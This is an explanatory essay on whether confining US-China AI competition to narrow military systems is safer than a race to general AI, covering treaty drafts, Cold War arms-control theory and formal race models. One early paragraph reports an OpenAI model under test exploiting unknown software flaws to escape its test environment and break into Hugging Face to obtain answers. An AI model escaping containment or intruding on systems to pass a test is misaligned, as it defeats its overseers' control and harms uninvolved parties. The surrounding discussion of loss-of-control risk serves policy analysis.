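# Channeling AI rivalry into narrow military systems: a lesser risk or a new danger?

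## What it means to channel an AI rivalry

Channeling is a way of managing competition between states. Rivals agree not to compete in one field, and their efforts move into the fields left open. Negotiators may intend this shift, or it may be an unplanned side effect. Since 2024 several groups worried about advanced AI have published plans under which governments would stop or slow the race toward the most general and autonomous systems while work on specialized ones continued. Armies, cyber commands and police forces want many of these specialized systems, including software that flies a drone to its target, finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks or picks one face out of a crowd. People disagree about whether a rivalry confined to such systems would be a smaller danger or just a different one.

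In an arms race, two or more states compete to increase the number or quality of their weapons in response to what the others have or may soon have. Fear of a rival's weapons can drive the race even when it is mistaken. In arms control, rivals agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. Unlike in disarmament, they expect to remain armed rivals. Because they distrust each other, much of the bargaining is about verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping its word.

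Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers but remained free to put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Those sea- and air-launched missiles were a simple example of a permitted field, which is a kind of weapon or system that an agreement leaves states free to compete in.

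### Narrow systems, general agents and loss of control

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, built by the company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it can do nothing else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is an essay by a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It distinguishes narrow systems from general ones by what people can predict about them. A strong chess program makes moves that no human foresees, but it will only play chess. With a general system, people cannot be sure in advance even what sorts of things it will do.

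A general agent is an AI system that can plan and act on its own across most kinds of intellectual work. The nearest examples today are the agents that companies build on models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. A user states a goal, and the agent searches for information, writes and runs programs, and corrects its own mistakes over many steps with little supervision. Aguirre breaks the idea into autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at the task. A self-driving car, for example, has a good deal of autonomy but very little generality. He sees the gravest risks in systems that have all three properties to a high degree, and he places superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, above those systems.

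These plans mainly address the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry comes from how developers make modern AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can yet identify a system's goals from those numbers or set a goal by editing them. A small version of the problem has already occurred. An OpenAI model under test used previously unknown software flaws to get out of its sealed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers. People could still shut that model down, but the fear is that they could not shut down a later system that is more capable and plans further ahead.

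### What the proposals close and what they leave open

Aguirre would close off the development of general AI with a cap on computation. Governments would forbid any AI system that took more than 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications on a chip) to train, or that ran faster than 10^20 operations per second. Computation is only a rough measure of capability, so he does not expect the cap alone to keep out dangerous general agents, and he adds legal liability for systems below it. A developer whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm it caused, even if no one could prove fault, and executives could face personal penalties. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a safe harbor and face only ordinary liability. His aim is to "channel AI development toward safer alternatives."

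Aguirre has companies in mind there, not armies. In his pages on national security, he calls for a large public program to build secure and controllable AI in place of a race to general AI, and he proposes no ban on military systems. He asks only that AI in weapons and command systems be trustworthy and secure, which he says current AI is not. Elsewhere he criticizes the European Union's AI Act for exempting military AI, and he lists an arms race in AI-powered weapons among the harms that general AI could bring. His risk tiers suggest how he might regulate a weapon. A drone that flew and chose targets by itself, as well as an expert could, would be strong in two of the three properties, so its maker would have to register the training and submit a safety case to national authorities. In practice, a state would be judging the safety of its own weapons. Liability for harm is also an odd way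 to regulate a weapon, whose purpose is to do harm, and he does not work through the case.

As Aguirre describes it, *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would use categorical bans instead of his graduated rules and have a single international body carry out all frontier development. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own. States could still compete in anything the bans did not cover, so the scope for competition would depend on how negotiators worded them.

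The fullest legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. States would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need prior approval and monitoring throughout, and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor a report. The two sets of limits are far apart.

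| Training computation (operations) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| about 2 × 10^20 | AlphaFold, on figures that Aguirre gives |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins, in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of models older than the agreement, same draft |
| 10^24 | Ban on new training runs, same draft |
| about 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025 |
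| about 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 |
| 10^27 | Cap proposed by Aguirre |

To enforce the limits, states would move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities. The threshold is the computing power of sixteen H100s, the Nvidia data-center chips that Scher and colleagues use as their unit. Running at half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone outside the monitored sites could therefore easily train small models but could hardly break the ban. Limits on computation alone would not work for long, because better methods have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general systems and into faster AI chips.

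Under the eighth article, research on application-specific AI is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The examples are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. The coalition's technical body could also license particular uses, such as self-driving vehicles, to exceed the 10^24 limit, unless the United States or China objected.

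No article bans or exempts military AI, so the general rules apply, and these depend on a model's size. Training AlphaFold took about a fiftieth of the computation at which monitoring begins, so an army could train a guidance or image-recognition model of that scale without telling anyone. For a mid-sized model, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the site, see the training code and data, and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A defense ministry would be unlikely to show its main rival how it trains a targeting system, so armed forces would probably keep to small models or press for a special license.

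Scher and colleagues accept in their notes that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want foreign monitors in their data centers. They allow less intrusive checks there, though someone must still confirm that the chips are not doing forbidden work. Their enforcement article would let states answer a violation, as a last resort, with cyber sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, so the parties would need to keep the means for both. The only restraint on a permitted weapon is in an appendix that sketches a possible path to the treaty, presented as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation. In that scenario, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. Competition in narrow military systems would continue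 under the draft mainly as a side effect of which AI work it prohibits.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would restrict AI much less than the MIRI draft. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a verified deal between the United States and China to prevent runaway "intelligence explosions," in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. General AI would continue to advance at a slower pace, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and reach superintelligence around 2040. The deal would therefore allow general agents, and armed forces would presumably have far stronger systems to draw on than under the MIRI draft. The plan has four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI across many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible by destroying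 newly built computing capacity if the deal collapses. None of these is a rule about weapons, although Kokotajlo counts a third world war among the main dangers of the present race.

### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty today bars countries from competing to build general AI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Soon afterward, Scher and colleagues conceded that governments did not yet have the will for an agreement like the one they proposed.

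The closest thing to a forum for one dates from September 2026, when Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, made a state visit to Washington. The White House then announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that both leaders agreed to call the whole technology "super intelligence," the term President Trump prefers. So despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general, and it commits neither side to any limit on superintelligence in the sense used in the proposals.

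The channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had pressed for it in talks before the summit, where the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. The MIRI scheme places secure lines of communication between senior officials in the second of its six stages, well before any limit on training.

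Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it must not drift toward global governance. Stan reports that Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. The two governments set a deadline of November 2026 for their next exchange.

### The two positions

Supporters of moving the race into narrow military systems argue first that its harms would be easier to recover from. Scher and colleagues grant that AI used as a tool could wreck economies, weaken nuclear deterrence, spread biological weapons and entrench police states. They call these possible catastrophes unprecedented but think humanity can probably survive them. It could not recover from losing control to systems more capable than itself, because nobody would be left in a position to correct the mistake. Supporters also think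 the race for general AI is a cause of war. Aguirre argues that a government that saw a rival close to such a system would expect to end up powerless, and so would have strong reason to sabotage or attack the project first. A contest in drones or cyber tools gives no one the same reason for panic, and survivors can later negotiate limits on those weapons too. On this view, moving the rivalry somewhere less dangerous is worthwhile even if it continues and grows more expensive.

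Critics answer that narrow weapons can still be dangerous. If a treaty closed off general AI, they say, the money, engineers and ambition behind it would move into autonomous weapons, cyber offense and surveillance. Automated forces on two sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene, and a malfunction or misread signal could start a war between nuclear powers before any leader had decided on one. Better surveillance would help governments crush opposition at home. It could also expose the submarines and mobile missiles that a state relies on to answer a nuclear attack, and a state that fears losing those weapons has a reason to use them early. The competition might not stay within the treaty's limits either. The line between narrow and general systems is blurred, and military secrecy would lead each side to suspect the other of crossing it. A bad enough scare over narrow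 systems could send both sides back to racing for general AI, with more chips, more trained people and less trust than before.

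## Strategic theory: what makes one kind of competition safer than another

Around 1960 a group of American strategists stopped treating disarmament as the purpose of arms control and began to ask which weapons made war likely. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that arms control should make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. None of these aims requires rivals to stop competing. Two rivals that spend heavily on missile submarines, which are hard to find and can therefore wait out an attack, may be less likely to fight than two rivals with a few bombers parked on open airfields.

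Schelling had argued much of this a year earlier in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that the journal *Daedalus* later reprinted (Schelling, 2005). He objected to the habit of talking about "levels" of armament, as though a country could only go up or down. He argued that rivals might do better to bargain for more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones, and that a good bargain could cost more than having none. Such bargains did not depend on trust, because the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose from a false alarm or from a situation that favored whoever shot first, and each could see that while thinking the worst of the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought this was the founding idea of the field, and wrote in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common.

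The three aims can conflict. Schelling saw some virtue in "inhumane" weapons that could devastate cities but not hit missiles, because neither side would gain by using them first. They would make war less likely but more destructive. Cheap drones might do the opposite, since leaders who expect to lose machines rather than soldiers may be more willing to start a war. Anyone who calls a permitted field safer therefore has to say which aim they mean.

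### Races in numbers and races in quality

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) made the best-known case for redirecting a race. He asked when arms races lead to war and when they substitute for it. He distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. He thought quantitative races were more dangerous.

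One difference between kinds of competition is their effect on the balance of power. In a race of numbers, the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and stays there, which gives the side about to lose a reason to fight while it still can. A new kind of weapon wipes out much of the old lead. When Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with heavy guns, its older battleships lost much of their value. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older ships to Germany's 26, but it had authorized only twelve Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. Huntington believed that leads in technology never last, because scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and by his account it trailed by only ten months with the hydrogen bomb.

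His other reason was that a race in numbers puts a heavier burden on the public. It takes more men and money every year, so governments have to stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, and eventually the public may prefer war to continuing the race. In a race in quality, new weapons replace old ones, and scientists and specialized firms do most of the work. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships.

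Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and his own day. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, it sorted them by type and outcome, drawing on judgments by Charles Fairbanks and others. Of the twelve races other than the Soviet-American one, which was still going on, six were purely about numbers, and four of those ended in war. The other six involved quality at some stage, and only one ended in war.

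This evidence is weaker than it looks. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight. Four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, so they are hardly independent evidence. The editors also counted the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war. Huntington's own conclusion was more careful than the way people use it. He wrote that a race in numbers is more likely to come to a definite end, whether in war, in an agreement or in victory for one side.

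He also described channeling, decades before anyone proposed it for AI. He wrote that arms agreements seldom disarm anybody, but close certain areas of competition and "direct that competition into other channels." He thought narrow agreements were the easiest to reach because each side can foresee how they will affect the balance of power. He concluded that until world politics changed fundamentally, a qualitative race between the superpowers "may well be a most desirable form of competition." He was comparing such a race with war, including limited war, not with an end to the race.

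Supporters of confining the AI rivalry to narrow systems can cite that conclusion, but some of the reasoning behind it counts against their proposal. Huntington warned against bans on innovation. He feared that if the superpowers outlawed long-range missiles, they would build more aircraft and bases instead, which was the worse kind of race. By the same logic, a ban on general AI might lead states to stockpile drones. The MIRI draft reduces this problem because it still permits research on specialized AI, which allows some competition in quality. Huntington also found that war is most likely early in a race and just before the lead changes hands. An agreement that sent much more money into a young field could create both conditions at once.

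On the other hand, Huntington's confidence in qualitative races depends on the claim that no lead lasts. Superintelligence may be the exception, because a state could use a first success in AI research to speed up the next. If so, the race to general AI lacks the feature that made other qualitative races tolerable, and his argument is a reason to end it.

Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, raised a different objection in the reprint. Stone argued that by the 1980s the real danger was a war nobody wanted, caused by short warning times or by escalation from a smaller fight. An equal balance does little to prevent such a war. Even if the risk is low in any one year, it adds up over two or three extra decades of racing.

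### From counting weapons to judging them

Schelling raised a related worry in a 1985 article, complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because interest had moved from the character of weapons to their numbers. Schelling, whom Krepon (2013) quotes at length in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, wrote that nobody ever gave a convincing reason, apart from saving money, for preferring smaller numbers. He wanted each side to have cheap, reliable retaliatory weapons that could survive a first strike but were no use for launching one. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) lists the qualities that Schelling thought negotiators had neglected, including speed of delivery, accuracy, readiness, the number of warheads for each target, and whether a weapon could be recalled after launch.

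So Schelling would not have accepted that a race in quality is inherently safer. In 1960 he had already blamed the previous fifteen years of weapon developments for the most alarming features of the nuclear standoff, because they had raised the reward for starting a war and "inhumanly compressed" the time for deciding whether to. These were improvements in quality, made in the sort of race Huntington was recommending. The two views are compatible only if states compete to improve the right qualities, such as how well a weapon survives an attack, and not how quickly it can destroy the enemy's weapons.

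Both Krepon and Cameron think Schelling's standard is too narrow. Krepon replies that the number of weapons still shows the world whether nuclear danger is growing or shrinking, and that progress in cutting it helps hold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Cameron argues that American leaders of the 1960s and 1970s wanted arms control not only to stabilize the balance but also to keep West Germany and others from building nuclear bombs. Some of the technical advances that Schelling deplored helped prevent this by reassuring allies that the United States could still defend them. A weapon that is bad for stability between two rivals may therefore slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

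### Why striking first matters so much

Jervis explains the theory behind Schelling's complaint. Its central idea is crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Without it, two governments that both prefer peace can still end up at war, because each fears that the other will attack and knows that the other has the same fear. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. It removes much of the reward for striking first.

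A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let P be what a leader thinks continued peace is worth, F the value of striking first and S the value of suffering the first blow, with P the best of the three and S the worst. Waiting is a gamble between P and S. Striking looks better once the leader believes that the chance of an enemy attack is greater than

(P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose a leader values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering the first blow at −100. The leader strikes only if an enemy attack seems more than 60 percent likely. This threshold can change even if the leader remains equally peaceful. If new weapons can destroy most of the enemy's forces on the ground, striking first might be worth −20, and the threshold falls to 20 percent. If the enemy's forces are nearly invulnerable, striking first might be worth −95, and the threshold rises to 95 percent.

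Jervis noticed that the early theorists mostly left out the value of peace itself, which may be the most important factor for AI. A government with the fear Aguirre describes, that it will be powerless once a rival builds general AI first, may rate continued peace at −50 instead of 0. With the original weapons, the threshold for striking first then drops from 60 percent to 20 percent, the same drop as when the weapons became much better at a first strike. This is the strongest strategic reason to stop the race to general AI but allow lesser contests, which a state with a second-strike force can survive losing.

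Jervis does not claim that the theory explains every war. Some wars begin because an aggressive state thinks it can win, as in 1939, and then the remedy is strength rather than reassurance. Stability between nuclear forces may also make smaller fights more tempting, since neither side believes the other would risk everything over them, a problem strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Permitted competition in drones and cyberattacks would take place at that lower level. Jervis answers that no one can keep small fights separate from large ones. In the Cuban missile crisis, the loss of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba convinced President Kennedy that the situation had become too dangerous. A local Soviet officer had shot it down against Moscow's wishes.

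### Six tests for a permitted field

One can draw from this literature several tests for whether a field is a safer place to compete. The first two, the gain from striking first and the time leaders have to decide, come directly from Schelling and Jervis. The concern about time applies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Critics fear flash escalation, in which automated forces start or widen a fight faster than people can intervene.

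The U-2 incident suggests a third test, who is harmed when the weapon malfunctions. An accident that kills a country's own troops is a tragedy for that country, but one that hits a rival's ship can start a war. The fourth test, drawn from Cameron's history, is how easily the weapon spreads, because each new owner can start a conflict that draws in the others. The fifth is verification. Schelling pointed out that verification can become harder during negotiations, as it did when scientists discovered between two conferences that underground nuclear tests were easier to hide than previously thought. The last test, reversibility, comes mainly from the debate about AI and hardly appears in the Cold War writing on limited measures.

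In the table below, "open" marks judgments that theory cannot make and that depend on evidence from experiments, accidents and actual use.

| Test | Autonomous weapons | Cyber offense | Surveillance | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from striking first | Large if swarms can destroy forces at their bases (open) | Large while the victim has not found the flaw; effect on nuclear command is open | Small in itself, large if it locates submarines and mobile missiles (open) | Possibly decisive |
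| Decision time | Seconds once fighting starts; risk of flash escalation is open | Long preparation, sudden effect (open) | Can lengthen warning, or shorten it through false alarms (open) | Months or years at first, perhaps very little if AI improves itself |
| Who bears an accident | People nearby, and both countries if a rival misreads it (open) | Often bystanders who use the same software | Mostly a state's own citizens; both sides if it produces a false warning | Potentially everyone |
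| Ease of spread | High for small drones | High, since code is easy to copy | High, since police and companies buy the same tools | Low while training needs thousands of chips; high once someone copies the finished system |
| Ease of verification | Poor, since a software update can remove the human operator | Very poor, since disclosure ruins the weapon | Poor, since civilian and military uses look alike | Fair for large training runs, and likely to get worse |
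| Reversibility | States can scrap the weapons, though not undo a war | Usually possible to repair the damage | Doubtful if it keeps a repressive government in power (open) | Possibly none |

The entry for striking first with general agents follows *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to general AI. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits can still retaliate. The model assumes that whoever comes second in the race to a general AI that obeys its owner will be dominated in every field and so will have no credible second strike. The entry is only as reliable as that assumption.

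No narrow field passes every test. Surveillance probably looks mildest to a general, but its worst effects could last longest. Verification is weakest in the three fields the proposals would leave open. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise argues that neither diplomacy nor technical verification is ready for military AI. This is a smaller problem for channeling than it first appears, because states need to verify the field they close, and frontier training, which uses thousands of specialized, expensive chips, is the easiest of the four to watch. In the permitted fields, they need to check only that nobody is hiding forbidden work.

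These judgments will also become outdated. Schelling warned that two rivals may welcome a satellite as a source of warning, then a year later see it as a targeting aid for a surprise attack. Some critics of the theory deny that anyone can sort weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds at all. Even the missile submarine, the standard example of a stabilizing weapon, can move close to a coast and fire with almost no warning. AI software is even harder to classify, because the same image-recognition model can help guard a missile base or help find one.

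### States choose fields where they are strong

A cautious outsider might use these tests to pick a permitted field, but governments often choose for other reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three purposes that people bring to negotiations. Those who blame war on military industries and the thinking they encourage want disarmament. Those who blame it on certain weapons want stability, as Schelling did. Those who blame it on certain states want advantage, and use agreements to restrain a dangerous rival while their own side stays strong.

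Maurer writes that states seeking advantage may use an arms agreement to push competition into areas that suit them. A sea power would like to make a rival land power compete in ships, and a country with better engineers would like to compete in quality instead of numbers. Such states treat an agreement as temporary and discard it when conditions change. Huntington had been blunter, calling most disarmament proposals a maneuver in the arms race. Maurer does not think this makes agreements worthless. The treaty limiting missile defense needed the support of two camps in the Nixon administration. One supported limits because it thought missile defense dangerous, and the other because Congress would not yet pay for a large American system.

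AI poses a difficulty because the two leading countries have different strengths. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, might find a contest in cheap autonomous weapons attractive. American negotiators would presumably want something in return, perhaps loose rules on cyber offense or on specialized military models. A trade between two militaries would then determine which kinds of competition were permitted, and each side might be allowed the weapons it is best at, which are also the ones the other side fears most.

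### How much severity can settle

Supporters of ending the general race can concede much of this, because their main argument, summarized in the last row of the table, is that humanity can probably survive the disasters that AI tools might cause, but not a loss of control. Scher and colleagues add that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power for dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They also argue that the halt has to come early, because once a developer has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm, governments would have to control every use of it as well as limit training.

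If all this is right, a world with more drone wars and police surveillance could still be the better choice. Schelling and Halperin's three aims do not account for this because they concern wars between states, and humanity could lose control of AI without a war.

The words "probably survive" are a weak point in the argument. Scher and colleagues do not defend this claim, although their list of tool risks includes the loss of nuclear deterrence and new biological weapons. Elsewhere in the report, they reject the idea that society can simply build defenses and adapt, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favor the attacker so heavily that defense is hopeless. A narrow tool for designing pathogens could be such a technology, so the distinction between narrow and general systems does not exactly match the distinction between survivable and unsurvivable risks.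 The match is closer for drones, cyber offense and surveillance, unless one of them leads to nuclear war.

Severity alone also does not determine how much extra risk of the lesser disasters is worth accepting. On these premises, closing one race is easy to defend if it makes a major war only slightly more likely, but if it makes war much more likely, the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured directly. Scher and colleagues see no such trade-off, since they expect a halt to reduce war, misuse and unemployment too.

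### Whether the two races are alternatives

All of these comparisons assume that the general race and the military race are separate, so that a treaty could stop one and leave the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that. The paper argues against an American race to superintelligence, not against channeling, but its account of the dangers is relevant to both. It describes two old dangers, that a country that races may lose or may set off a war, and a new one, that humanity may lose control of what the winner builds.

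The race to general AI creates a danger of war partly because it also speeds up military AI. Armed forces automate more, leaders get less time in a crisis, and some governments may let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they will not. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that is losing ground could still be tempted to do so, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand," a system for automating launch decisions, as a precedent.

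Uncertainty adds to the danger. Inspectors can't count AI as they count missiles and planes, and tests of what it can do are often wrong, so two rivals may both believe they would win. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, since a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Some analysts also fear that AI will find submarines and mobile missiles or make a perfect missile defense possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues observe that the fear alone could make states quick to attack.

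The military race is therefore neither a safe alternative to the dangerous general race nor even separate from it. But this does not clearly favor the critics of channeling. If the general race drives military automation, closing it would slow the military race too, which supporters could count as a further benefit. Channeling should be judged by which dangers would remain. A treaty that closed the general race, if it held, would remove much of the fear of a sudden, permanent defeat by superintelligence, and with it the best reason for a preventive attack. It would do far less about the dangers from automated command systems, compromised networks or the search for hidden missiles, because narrow AI is enough to create them. Those dangers could even grow if, as critics expect, resources from the general race moved into these areas.

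Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race will start one. They think steering AI toward uses that help defenders may be more feasible than restricting what it can do, though they concede that whether and how anyone could shift the balance toward defense needs more research. In the meantime, they want states to share what they learn about making AI safe, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

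## Formal models and estimates: putting the two risks on one scale

To decide how much extra risk of war is worth accepting to avoid a loss of control, we need to know how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Several researchers have built mathematical models of the race to general AI, and others have asked experts how likely a disaster is. The models are useful mainly for working out whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and are little help in estimating how large the risk is, because the modelers choose the input numbers.

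### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winning AI works safely is the winner's s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

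A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers cutting it by a small amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is x × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs x/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals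 the cost:

s = µ / (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

A larger µ means that skill counts for more relative to recklessness. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such rivals, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. At µ = 2, two bitter rivals take every precaution.

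The picture gets worse when teams learn more. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones gamble. If every team knows every other's, the leader can afford precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a close race is a dangerous one. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
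| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk in this model. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. This is because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The model is always at least as safe when teams know no one's capability, including their own, as when they have some knowledge. Knowing only one's own capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's. With µ = 1, e = 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

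Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should merge, share discoveries and build trust, which is close to what *A Narrow Path* later proposed for governments. Their result about information complicates arms control. Inspectors under a treaty like the MIRI draft would learn much about how close each side was to a general agent. That knowledge would be harmless while the treaty held, but if the treaty collapsed, the two countries would begin racing with knowledge of each other's progress, which is the most dangerous condition in the table for bitter rivals.

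### When making a weapon safer adds to the danger

A second model fits the permitted fields better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) defines "AI weapons" broadly enough to include drone swarms, cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and disinformation. Two states compete to be the first to gain a real advantage from using such a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. The most capable version gives the state its best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war. Both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

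In one worked case, the two states are moderately hostile and one is ahead. If the most capable version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most capable version they have. Reducing the risk from 18 percent to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation.

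The effect ends once a weapon is safe enough that both sides already use it. Further improvements then only reduce the risk. Very hostile states reach that point at a lower level of safety, because they would deploy even a fairly dangerous weapon. The exact thresholds depend on assumed values, such as a one-in-four chance per period of learning more about the technology. The calculation also uses the safest stable outcome in each case, so real governments could do worse.

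This matters for proposals to make a permitted race tolerable by making its weapons more reliable, such as Aguirre's call for trustworthy military AI. Armies may use a more reliable system in riskier ways, or sooner. In the model, a laggard with no hope of winning gives up, but one that is hostile and nearly level cuts corners for a chance to win, and may push the leader into cutting corners too. If negotiators let the United States and China each keep the weapons it is best at, each would be a capable laggard in the other's field.

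### When it pays a state to stop

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often say that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this with a model of two states that can either race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. C can be arbitrarily large, whereas in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues a disaster could be no worse than a hated rival's victory.

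Suppose the rival pauses. A state does better to pause as well if C is at least

(W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

Here q is the chance that the rival would win if both paused, and σ measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with σ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.8. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, about 2.2. Both states race if the cost is below 0.8, and both pause if it is above 2.2, even without trust. In between, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust and verification.

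If states become surer of what superintelligence requires (σ = 0.1), the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, and trust matters over a much wider range. If the winner's advantage then falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, the leader can pause, but the laggard still sees a reason to race.

The 15 percent is a judgment Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys in which the typical answer for extinction was nearer 5 percent. Using 5 percent instead raises the first threshold only to about 1.2, so their main point still holds. A government that thought the harm of a catastrophe even slightly greater than the benefit of winning might prefer a mutual pause.

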